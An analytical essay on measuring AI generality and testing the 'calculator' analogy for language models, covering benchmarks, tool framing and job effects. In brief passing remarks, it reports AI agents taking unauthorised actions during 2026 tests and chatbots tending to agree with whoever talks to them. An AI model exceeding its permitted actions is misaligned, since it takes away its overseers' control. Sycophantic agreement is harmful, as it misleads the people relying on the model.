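Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. They think evaluation needs only one of the three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, the assumption that a good system should do well on many tasks. The other two are stability, the assumption that a fixed list of tasks can stand for all the others, and realism, the assumption that a real inner quality, intelligence, produces the scores.

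They argue against realism partly on the grounds that no field has agreed on what intelligence is. They also compare models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles often presented as a test of intelligence, and LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and find that a model that does better on one often doesn't do better on the other. Test scores could be correlated, they say, because the tests make overlapping demands, without any single ability behind them, as Thomson argued a century ago.

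One illustration of the point involves three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but the three sports require incompatible things. The third optimises average performance over all three sports and succeeds. The comparison is unfair, though, because the third engineer knew about polo from the start. The example mainly shows the value of a complete list of tasks, which nobody has for AI.

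Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

generality = Σ Q(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task. The sum weights each score by this probability, so a calculator again scores highly if most of the tasks are arithmetic. A system with full marks on half the tasks and none on the rest also gets the same result as one with half marks on every task, although most people would call the second system more general.

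Dhar and colleagues accept that an average isn't enough, since one system may fail the easy problems and another the hard ones. They therefore add a measure of spread, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula is different. The original measures how far a system's successes lie from the easy end, while theirs measures how far the successes lie from their own average difficulty. With their formula, a program that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and a program that solves only problems of difficulty 6 to 10 both get a spread of 2.3, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two kinds of system it was added to tell apart.

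Their practical advice to test on more tasks is sounder than the formula, because it does improve the estimate. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 4 randomly chosen tasks has a typical error of 10 points, and an average over 100 has an error of 2 points. Adding more questions to the same 4 tasks would hardly help. But adding tasks works only if evaluators draw them at random from all those that matter, and benchmark designers usually pick tasks that are easy to mark.

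Evaluators can record how well a model does without a theory of intelligence. But to predict how it will do on new kinds of task, they need a reason to think those tasks resemble the old ones. Dhar and colleagues' reason is that related tasks share structure. This is a weaker assumption than a single inner intelligence, but it is still an assumption about what underlies the scores.

### Ten domains of human cognition

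*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, mostly following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from factor analyses of mental tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

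| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each with its own points. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. Evaluators grade a system by hand, using example questions and any good benchmarks available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores. They leave out physical skills and don't claim to measure economic usefulness.

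A simple calculator would earn at most 3 points on this test, 2 for arithmetic and 1 for quick calculation. It would probably earn fewer, because the arithmetic questions include word problems that it can't read. GPT-4 already has all 3 of those points, so it dominates the calculator, and no choice of weights could put the calculator ahead. The calculator gets no extra points for being a million times faster than any person at sums, because marks stop at the level of a well-educated adult.

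#### Workarounds and mixed abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it answers, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They think such workarounds are inefficient and hide real gaps, and that a very long record eventually overloads the model.

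Whether a workaround should count depends on what the score is for. If the score measures what a system can do, then a system that reliably recalls last week's meeting from its notes should get credit for recalling it, just as a person with a poor memory might by keeping a diary. But any inefficiency in the workaround could still hurt results if the notes stop working on projects that last for months.

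Reporting separate scores also assumes that each test mainly measures the ability it is named after. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a box-searching test of working memory. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The language models always had this record. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information. A score of 0.63 labelled "working memory" would mostly reflect how well the model reads pictures.

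*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that earlier efforts to profile AI abilities don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people robustly, and it proposes its own classification of the abilities an AGI should match. A longer list of abilities would leave fewer gaps, but it wouldn't determine how much weight each ability should get.

### Rating what each question demands

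A benchmark average is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one question. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, but we can't work out from that score its chance of solving the easiest problem or the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and they start by analyzing the questions instead of the models.

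Researchers wrote rating guides for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven are demands on cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds. Five are demands on areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each guide describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

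Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample themselves and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect, which is about the same as the average agreement of 0.83 among the five people before they reached a consensus.

They then tested 15 language models on the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they selected the questions where that demand is the highest, plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. If an examiner added many copies of the hardest questions,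 the model's average would drop below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

A model's measured ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Adding a calculator to a factor analysis can change what the factor means for every system in the sample, but adding one here would leave the other systems' profiles unchanged. The calculator's own profile would be close to zero throughout, because the questions are written in words. A person could read each question and type in the right sum, but that person would then be supplying the comprehension and most of the reasoning.

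#### Predicting success on new questions

Researchers can predict whether a system will succeed on a question by comparing each ability in its profile with the question's demand for that ability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is below the demand, and its surplus in the third doesn't make up for that.

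For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical model for each language model. This statistical model estimates the language model's chance of success from the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. On the kinds of question used in training, it distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best rival methods, which use the question's text, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks not included in its training, it predicted substantially better than the best rival. This is good evidence that the scales measure something beyond the particular tests, though all the questions were written text and few required any social or spatial reasoning.

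The profiles also show differences that a single total score would hide. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding minds.

Zhou and colleagues adapted the abilities from earlier classifications, and other researchers might divide them differently. Ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two of the other ratings, so it is barely a separate dimension in these benchmarks. The levels also have no common unit, so a 4 in logic isn't equivalent to a 4 in chemistry. The scales are still practical. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses sixteen such ratings to pick small sets of questions that are cheaper to run than whole benchmarks.

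### Adding the profile up again

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the gap between GPT-5's 57 points and 100 measures how far AI still has to go, but the size of that gap depends on how they combine the ten scores. The next table shows the same scores combined in other ways, assuming the calculator earns all 3 points it could.

| Method of combining | Calculator | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
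| Equal weights | 3 | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and mathematics share half the weight | 4 | 36 | 68 |
| Storing long-term memories has half the weight | 2 | 15 | 32 |
| Score of the worst domain, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of domains with at least 5 points | 0 | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5 scores at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting puts it behind GPT-4. But its distance from 100 ranges from 32 to 68 points across the three weighted totals, though its abilities are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead. They write that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile, although the paper's summary includes the totals.

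"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If that is right, adding up the scores for each domain is the wrong method, because strength in mathematics can then make up for a lack of memory. Scoring by the worst domain would fit the comparison better, but it would give GPT-4, GPT-5 and a calculator the same score of zero.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement. It scores each family of tests separately, using the system's worst result in that family, and a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. This avoids weights, but someone who sets a high threshold for memory and a low one for music is making much the same judgment about which matters more. Strict thresholds also discard information. If all ten of Hendrycks's domains had thresholds above zero, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both fail, despite the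 30 points between them.

Thresholds are easier to defend when they come from a particular job. A clinic that wants to transcribe consultations needs a system that hears well and writes accurately, but may not care whether it remembers last week's patients. Memory would matter a great deal to a firm that wants an assistant for a year-long project. The clinic and the firm can judge the same profile differently. In the same way, the demands of a single question determine which of the 18 abilities matter for answering it.

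## What the comparison with a calculator proves

A calculator has one unbeatable skill and almost no others, however evaluators score it. People use this fact to support four conclusions about AI: that high scores don't show understanding, that AI is only a bundle of separate skills, that it is just a tool, and that it will help workers without replacing them. Each conclusion needs its own premises, and the calculator example supports only some of those premises. Bostrom uses calculators to illustrate what a narrow system is, and his illustration doesn't depend on any of these arguments.

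### Beating people without understanding

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the University of Sydney article on exam results, call it a category error to credit a machine with understanding because of its scores. Their calculator comparison has two premises:

1. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person.
2. A calculator does not understand mathematics.
3. Therefore, a machine can beat everyone at a task without understanding it.

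The calculator is a counterexample to the belief that whatever beats everyone at a task must understand it, and one counterexample is enough to refute that belief.

Riemer and Peter also conclude that language models lack understanding, but the comparison with a calculator can't establish this. A tape recorder can play back a lecture perfectly without understanding it, but this doesn't show that the lecturer didn't understand it. Their conclusion needs a separate premise about how language models work. Riemer and Peter's premise is that these models derive their abilities from patterns in text and have nothing underneath the language, whereas people have needs, goals and bodies. Diehl's is that language models have no internal model of the world and so can't tell truth from falsehood. Either premise might be true, but the comparison with a calculator isn't evidence for it.

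René Descartes made a more careful argument of this kind in 1637. In a passage in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, he allows that machines might do many things as well as people or better. But he thought they would fail at other things, and that these failures would show they did not act from knowledge, because reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. He therefore treated the failures as the evidence and gave little weight to the successes. A calculator fails his test because it cannot answer questions in words. A language model can, so anyone applying the test would have to try it on many kinds of task before reaching a verdict.

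#### One score and many scores

A single skill is weak evidence of general ability because many machines have it and most of them can do little else. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 machines, and ten of them can do general office work. All ten can do arithmetic, but so can 495 of the other 990. If a machine passes an arithmetic test, the chance that it is one of the ten rises only from 1 percent to about 2 percent, because 505 machines pass.

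Suppose the machine also passes nine tests of other kinds, such as summarising a report or planning a trip. If the ten office machines pass everything, and each of the other 990 has an independent 50 percent chance of passing each test, about one of the 990 will pass all ten. A machine that passes them all then has a 91 percent chance of being an office machine. The calculator comparison is therefore a good objection to relying on one score, but a weak objection to relying on many different ones.

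The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the answers to all ten have leaked and the same 495 machines have memorised them, passing ten tests is no better evidence than passing one, and the chance stays at 2 percent. Riemer and Peter suspect that AI developers also cram for well-known benchmarks. Their main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Its designers rejected every question that leading models could already answer, so early scores were bound to be low. OpenAI's o1 got 8 percent in early 2025. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3 percent.

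Riemer and Peter conclude that the models have only become better at the kinds of question in the exam. They may be right, but general improvement would also raise the score. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the same models also improved on questions nobody could have trained them for. The exam is also a narrow sample, since 41 percent of its questions are mathematics.

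A machine can have one skill without having a closely related one. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190, but researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. In 2025, a team at Apple found that every model it tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. A high score on the original problems therefore did not reliably predict a high score on even slightly altered ones. The comparison with a calculator likewise shows that we can infer little about a machine's other skills from one superhuman skill, unless we have separate evidence that those skills occur together.

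### A larger bundle of calculators

A sceptic can accept that language models do many things and still deny that this makes them general. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs benchmarks, expressed the main idea in a New York Times story by Metz (2026), *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. In the version that The Indian Express published, Chollet says that AI has no general intelligence and that what it has is "a lot of different skills". He doesn't mention calculators there, but others complete the argument with them:

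1. An AI system is a collection of separate skills.
2. Each of these skills is narrow, like a calculator's skill at arithmetic.
3. Adding narrow skills together produces only a larger collection of narrow skills.
4. Therefore, an AI system remains narrow however many tasks it can do.

If generality means range, the conclusion contradicts itself, because a large enough collection of skills has a wide range. The argument makes sense only if generality means something more, such as the ability to learn. *Defining AI Agents* attributes to Morris and colleagues the requirement that a general system also be able to learn new skills. A fixed collection of skills would fail that requirement, however large it was.

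The third premise is also false as a general rule, since a whole can do things that none of its parts can. Computers are an example. A NAND gate is a circuit that takes two signals, outputs 0 if both are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Yet engineers can build an entire computer out of NAND gates, and that computer will run any program that fits in its memory.

Calling an AI system a bundle of tools leaves out the skill of combining them. Suppose an office has a translation program, a calculator and a program that writes polite letters. A Portuguese customer sends a list of items and asks what they would cost. An employee has to run the letter through the translation program, find the prices, type them into the calculator, and give the total to the letter-writing program. A single system that handles the whole request must also choose these steps and carry the results between them, which none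 of the three programs can do.

The first premise might be partly true. A common factor doesn't refute it, because Thomson showed that many small unrelated processes could produce one. The Indian Express story also describes companies adding skills one area at a time, by having models work through thousands of mathematics problems and learn which methods lead to right answers. But a collection that grows this way still differs from a collection of calculators.

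In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) agree that AI isn't special in surpassing people at particular tasks, because chainsaws, pocket calculators and aeroplanes do too. But they point out that before AI, engineers could automate a task only if somebody could write down the rules for it. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a friend in a baby photograph or making a persuasive argument, although people do both. Modern AI systems learn such tasks from examples, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle without studying the physics of gyroscopes. So a collection of learned skills, unlike a collection of calculators, isn't limited to tasks with known rules and can include any task for which developers can find enough examples or feedback.

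Chollet's evidence that AI lacks general intelligence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark he released in March 2026. Its hundreds of puzzles resemble small video games and come without instructions. Untrained people of average ability can solve them, but the leading AI systems had mastered none when the newspaper story appeared in April. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard version of the test. A fixed collection of skills shouldn't be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the result counts against the bundle argument, unless the developers had trained the model on very similar games.

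### Where "a calculator for words" came from

The programmer Simon Willison was the first to publish the phrase "a calculator for words", which critics usually attribute to Altman. He used it in Willison (2023), *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, a blog post of 2 April, to advise people who were treating ChatGPT as a search engine and getting invented facts. He suggested that they paste the facts into their question and ask the model to summarise or rewrite them, because it was best at working with language.

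Altman had already compared ChatGPT to calculators when schools began to ban it. According to Gizmodo's *The CEO Behind ChatGPT Says Schools Need to Get Over Their Cheating Fears*, he said that mathematics teachers had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested. He called generated text "a more extreme version of that", with more extreme benefits.

On 12 June 2023, Sam Altman told about 700 students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was a new tool in education, "sort of like a calculator for words", that would change how schools taught and examined people (The Japan Times, 2023). Keio University's *Open Dialogue Session Held Between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Keio Students* (2023) records the event. He repeated the phrase at Harvard in May 2024. Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he called the early alarm about calculators overblown and said ChatGPT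 could raise productivity enormously, as calculators had by freeing people from sums.

Altman was arguing that schools should adapt, and he never inferred that ChatGPT was as limited as a calculator. The Harvard report also has him calling for "real limits" on what AI tools may do. The dismissive version comes from a speaker at a 2024 panel on education, whom the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro heard say that generative AI was like a calculator and so "just a tool". Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, tells the story in order to reject the comparison. The speaker's reasoning was roughly this:

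1. A calculator is just a tool.
2. A language model does for words what a calculator does for numbers.
3. Therefore, a language model is just a tool.

The second premise is true of some uses, such as shortening a report the user supplied. But to support the conclusion, it has to hold for whatever makes a calculator "just a tool". That phrase can mean that the machine is narrow, that it is harmless, or that a person stays in charge of it, and how well the comparison holds depends on which meaning is intended.

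### What makes a calculator narrow

Four properties keep a calculator narrow, and a language model shares none of them fully.

| Property | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input format | Digits and a few operation keys | Any text, and often images or sound |
| Specified operations | The designers listed them all | Users find new uses that nobody listed |
| Known correct behaviour | One right answer to each sum | Often many good answers, or none that is easy to check |
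| No carry-over | Skill at sums helps with nothing else | Training on one kind of text may help with others |

The software developer Anthony Bucci pointed out the first two differences in a reply to Willison's post. In the passage Willison quotes, Bucci says that a calculator has a well-defined interface and well-defined uses, whereas a chatbot has "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". A calculator's manual can list everything the machine does, but nobody could write such a manual for a chatbot.

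Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, defends the phrase in ScienceAlert on the grounds that a language model calculates which words are likely to follow others. In his view, generative AI "is always just calculating". He points out that people also pick up statistical patterns in language. English speakers say "strong tea" and not "powerful tea" because they have heard the first far more often.

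Milak's description is accurate, but it doesn't help us decide whether a system is narrow. Every computer program consists of calculations, including programs for chess, weather forecasting and drawing, so the fact that a machine calculates doesn't show anything about its range. His example also weakens his contrast between machines and people. If speakers choose words partly by statistics and still understand them, then using statistics doesn't by itself show that a machine understands nothing.

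#### Whether anyone can check the answer

A calculator that divides 888 by 8 always gives 111. The blogger Andy Baio objected to Willison's analogy because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Willison accepted this as a flaw. Knowing whether an answer is right is a bigger problem than the variation. Developers can remove most of the variation by making the model pick the most likely next word every time, but it will still make mistakes.

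*The calculator analogy* (2026), a study by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues of the comparison in education, analyses this as a difference in how much work it takes to check an answer. A calculator gives the correct answer if the user types in the right sum. A language model can give a fluent but misleading reply even to a well-written request, so the user has to verify it. Rodriguez Louro makes the same complaint when she says that calculators don't invent legal cases. The amount of work varies between tasks. A programmer can run a model's code against a set of tests, but a reader who wants to check a summary of a long book may have to read the book.

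Voinea and colleagues also divide solving a problem into three stages: setting it up, carrying out the work, and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the middle stage. If four friends share a restaurant bill of £96, it can work out that each owes £24, but somebody has to choose the numbers and the operation. From a description of the evening, a language model could identify that one friend left before dinner, suggest that the others pay more, and draft the message asking for the money. Students can therefore hand over all the reasoning to a language model, which they could not do with a calculator.

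#### Where the comparison with schools holds

Voinea and colleagues don't reject the comparison altogether. In the 1970s, some teachers feared that children wouldn't be able to count if their calculator batteries ran out. Four later reviews pooled many experiments on calculators and computers in mathematics lessons and found mostly positive, small to moderate effects on learning. Pupils gained most when teachers designed lessons around the devices. Those who practised with calculators but sat exams without them gained little, though they didn't get worse.

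Four similar reviews of language models in education have also found positive effects on average, but this evidence is weaker because most of the experiments lasted only weeks and didn't check what students remembered afterwards. In one study, students who revised a draft written by AI showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote alone. The effect of either tool depends heavily on how teachers use it, which supports Altman's original point about adapting schools. The long-term effects of language models may not be as mild as those of calculators, because pupils with calculators still had to do two of the three stages themselves.

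### Narrow systems and tools

Rodriguez Louro gives five reasons why the comparison misleads people. She says generative AI invents things and tries to persuade, depends on exploited workers and scarce resources, weakens people's ability to decide for themselves, and reproduces social and linguistic bias. Her last reason is that it is an "everything machine" that can act as a therapist, companion or editor, sometimes in one sitting. Only this reason is directly about range. The others are reasons to doubt that AI is harmless, and most of them could apply to a narrow system too. For example, workers in Kenya sifted through traumatic material to help make ChatGPT, but a company could impose the same work on people to build a filter that only detects violent pictures.

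A narrow system is therefore not necessarily harmless, nor is it necessarily a tool. Narrowness concerns the range of things a system can do, whereas a system is a tool, in the sense that matters for control, if a person decides what it is for and directs its actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* makes this distinction for AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal. It treats autonomy and generality as separate properties, alongside how effectively an agent acts and how complex its goals are.

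| | A person directs each step | The system acts without step-by-step direction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Pocket calculator | Software that carries out share trades |
| General | Chatbot that redrafts a letter on request | Coding agent that plans and completes a project |

A general system can be used purely as a tool. An editor who asks a chatbot for three titles and picks one keeps control, whatever else the chatbot can do. Narrow systems can also act alone. Trading software may only be able to buy and sell, yet it can place orders while its owner is asleep, and a mistake in its rules could be expensive.

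The same language model can appear in either column of the bottom row. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system. A chatbot may wait for a new instruction after each reply, while a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can carry out many steps after a single request. The underlying model may have the same knowledge in both cases.

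Someone who calls AI "just a tool" to reassure people is making a claim about supervision, and that claim has to be checked separately for each arrangement. AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, although their developers had meant them to be tools. Altman's remark at Harvard that AI tools "should do what their users want" describes an aim, and the fact that calculators meet it doesn't show that an AI system does.

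### Why calculators didn't replace accountants

Metz's story also uses the calculator to discuss jobs. It presents the case of some researchers and economists who expect AI to add to what workers can do without replacing them. Pocket calculators could add and multiply much faster than people, the story says in The Indian Express, but this didn't mean that a calculator could replace an accountant. The argument is as follows:

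1. Calculators far surpassed accountants at arithmetic.
2. Calculators did not replace accountants, because accountants also do other things.
3. AI systems far surpass many workers at some of their tasks.
4. Therefore, AI will assist those workers and not replace them.

The conclusion needs another premise, that AI will remain unable to do the workers' other tasks, or will do them only at too high a price. Calculators could not learn to interview clients, but AI systems have been gaining new abilities, so a list of what they can't do this year is a poor guide to the next decade. The story's example is programming, where models write code very quickly but, as of April 2026, still needed people to understand how the pieces fit into a larger application. Further training might close that gap.

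The economist Alex Imas makes a more cautious claim in the same story. He says that most jobs involve several tasks, and that workers may have more time for "bigger things" if AI automates only some of them. He adds that the outcome depends on which tasks AI automates, how, and when.

#### Assistance can still cost jobs

Even if no machine can do a whole job, employers may need fewer people. Suppose a firm has 20 bookkeepers who spend 80 percent of their time on work that software takes over. If the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, four people can do what remains, and the other 16 lose their jobs. If lower prices bring in five times as much business, the firm will need all 20.

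Accounts departments did shrink. Autor and Thompson report that employment of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent. According to MIT Sloan, these changes took place between 1980 and 2018, and the wage figure refers to real hourly pay. The main cause was computers and accounting software, which do much more than a pocket calculator. The clerks were not accountants, but they did much of the routine recording and arithmetic in the same offices, so looking only at accountants leaves out the workers whose tasks were closest to the machine's.

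Autor and Thompson explain why pay and employment moved in opposite directions by which tasks the software removed. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left difficult reconciliations. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so the clerks who stayed could earn more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder work of tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving mainly counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, and employment rose by 175 percent while wages fell by 13 percent.

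The pattern extends beyond these two occupations. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise required in 303 occupations by how specialised the vocabulary in their task descriptions was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Their paper *Expertise* adds that the same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. Proofreading, for example, is a minor chore for a professor but a professional skill for an editorial assistant, so a program that proofreads well may help the professor and threaten the assistant.

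This evidence comes from a period when computers needed explicit rules, so the accountant comparison may not carry over to AI. The tasks people kept were often ones nobody could write a procedure for, and AI systems can learn some of those from examples. Autor and Thompson therefore consider two futures. In one, people develop new kinds of expertise, as they did after earlier inventions, though the workers who lose out may not be the ones who gain. In the other, machines become so capable and cheap that human expertise loses its economic value. They consider the future highly uncertain, and the history of accounting can't rule out the second outcome.

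Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the calculator comparison "dangerously misguided" because it suggests that AI will replace people only in trivial skills. Someone who couldn't do long division could still manage well in life, so losing that skill to a machine did little harm. Far more jobs depend on writing, planning and weighing evidence.

#### Thinking and doing the job

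Some people try to supply the missing premise by denying that AI thinks. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) describes AI as "a tool, not a thinker" and concludes that it can automate the routine part of office work but not the part that requires thought. The post was responding to a prediction that all office work would disappear within 18 months. There are many reasons to doubt that prediction, but this one conflicts with what the calculator shows. Long division once required thought from everyone who did it, and calculators took it over without thinking. If a machine can do a task better than people without understanding it, its lack of understanding doesn't protect the people who do that task for a living.

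The Market Monetarist's argument about cost is better. AI needs large amounts of capital and energy, so it may cost more than the office workers it could replace. Calculators spread because they were cheap as well as accurate. Employers can measure the price of AI for a given job, and a high price could keep people in work even where a machine can do everything they do.

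## Whether breadth makes language models different in kind

Calculators left accountants most of their work because they could do nothing but sums. A language model can also explain a tax rule, draft a letter to the client and write the program that fills in the spreadsheet. The breadth argument concludes that this makes language models different in kind from calculators:

1. A narrow system performs one task, or a small fixed set of tasks that its designers chose.
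2. A language model is a single trained system that performs very many tasks, and nobody programmed most of them separately.
3. Users can give it new tasks in ordinary words, including tasks its designers never thought of.
4. Therefore, a language model is not a narrow system, and it differs in kind from a calculator.

The argument is only about range, so it doesn't settle whether language models understand anything or how well they do their tasks.

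### Who makes the argument

Researchers at Microsoft made an early version of this claim in 2023, when they reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Morris and colleagues listed it that year among a range of expert opinions. The claim is now mainly of historical interest, since later models do far better than GPT-4.

Also in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading chatbots were already general in several ways. The chatbots covered any topic that people had written about online, worked with images as well as text, and conversed in dozens of languages. Above all, they could learn a new task from the user's request. One example uses an invented word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters. A model whose training data didn't include the word can use the definition to suggest "give" and "take".

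Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if engineers chose all of them in advance. They compare the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose, unlike the calculating machines before it. They limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, users can pose in words, and somebody can score, so it doesn't cover folding laundry. A week later, Marcus (2023) rejected their conclusion in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

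Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, writes that chatbots go beyond the "highly specific, calculator-like kind of intelligence" of programs that excel at chess and Go. By her definition, a general intelligence combines material from different subjects and senses and responds flexibly to new situations, so dogs and octopuses qualify too. She denies that chatbots are AGI in the stricter sense of matching a normal person's abilities, because they invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, but are better than us at other things.

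The most recent version of this argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they take people as the standard example of general intelligence and write that "a pocket calculator lacks it, despite superhuman ability at calculations". They require breadth and also depth, meaning strong performance within each subject. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence, of which the lowest is adequate conversation, the middle includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026, they judged that the leading models had reached the lower two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November is a candidate for the highest, although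 a mathematician guided the model for months.

### A calculator, a computer and a language model

An ordinary computer also performs a wide range of tasks, so range alone can't be what is new about language models. Suppose a shop wants to sort 500 letters into complaints about late deliveries, complaints about prices, and everything else. A calculator can't do this, and a computer can do it only after a programmer has written a procedure. That procedure is hard to write. Searching for the word "late", for example, would miss a customer who writes that her daughter's birthday passed without the bicycle. With a language model, the shopkeeper only has to describe the three piles in a sentence.

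| | Calculator | General-purpose computer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Arithmetic | Anything for which somebody has written a program | Tasks that users can describe, with varying success |
| What a new task requires | A different machine | A new program | A description or a few examples |
| Who works out the method | The designers | The programmer | Usually the model |
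| Reliability | Correct within its limits | As good as the program | Varies, often unpredictably |

A language model can't compute anything that a computer can't, because it is a program running on a computer. It lets users state the result they want without working out the steps, but the results are somewhat less reliable.

Ordinary programs can only do tasks for which somebody can write down the rules. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the researcher Friedberg, who in 1958 described the alternative as a machine that can do things "without being told precisely how".

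The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests in a comment on Daily Nous that a universal computer can imitate any other computer if it has that computer's code, but that the intelligence may then lie in the code. On this view, a computer's range comes from the programmers who keep supplying it with new programs. A language model, by contrast, can do many tasks without any change to its parameters between requests.

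Kelly warns that universal machines are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. Likewise, being able to describe a task to a language model in words doesn't guarantee that the model will do it well, or soon enough to be useful.

### Skill that comes from broad training data

Language models learn from so much text that it may contain many examples of most ordinary tasks. Their breadth could then come from a very large store of separate skills, with little ability to handle anything new.

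Chollet explains why this matters by distinguishing skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it acquires new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things. But a machine's developers can raise its skill at a task by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data, and neither makes the machine better at learning anything else.

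Suppose two programs both win 80 percent of their games at a new card game, one after 30 practice games and the other after 3 million. They have equal skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. If a rule changes, the first program might recover in an evening, while the second might need another million games.

Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a table of situations and the best response to each. For a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, such a program could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its table. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had some of the same weakness. It beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When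 OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

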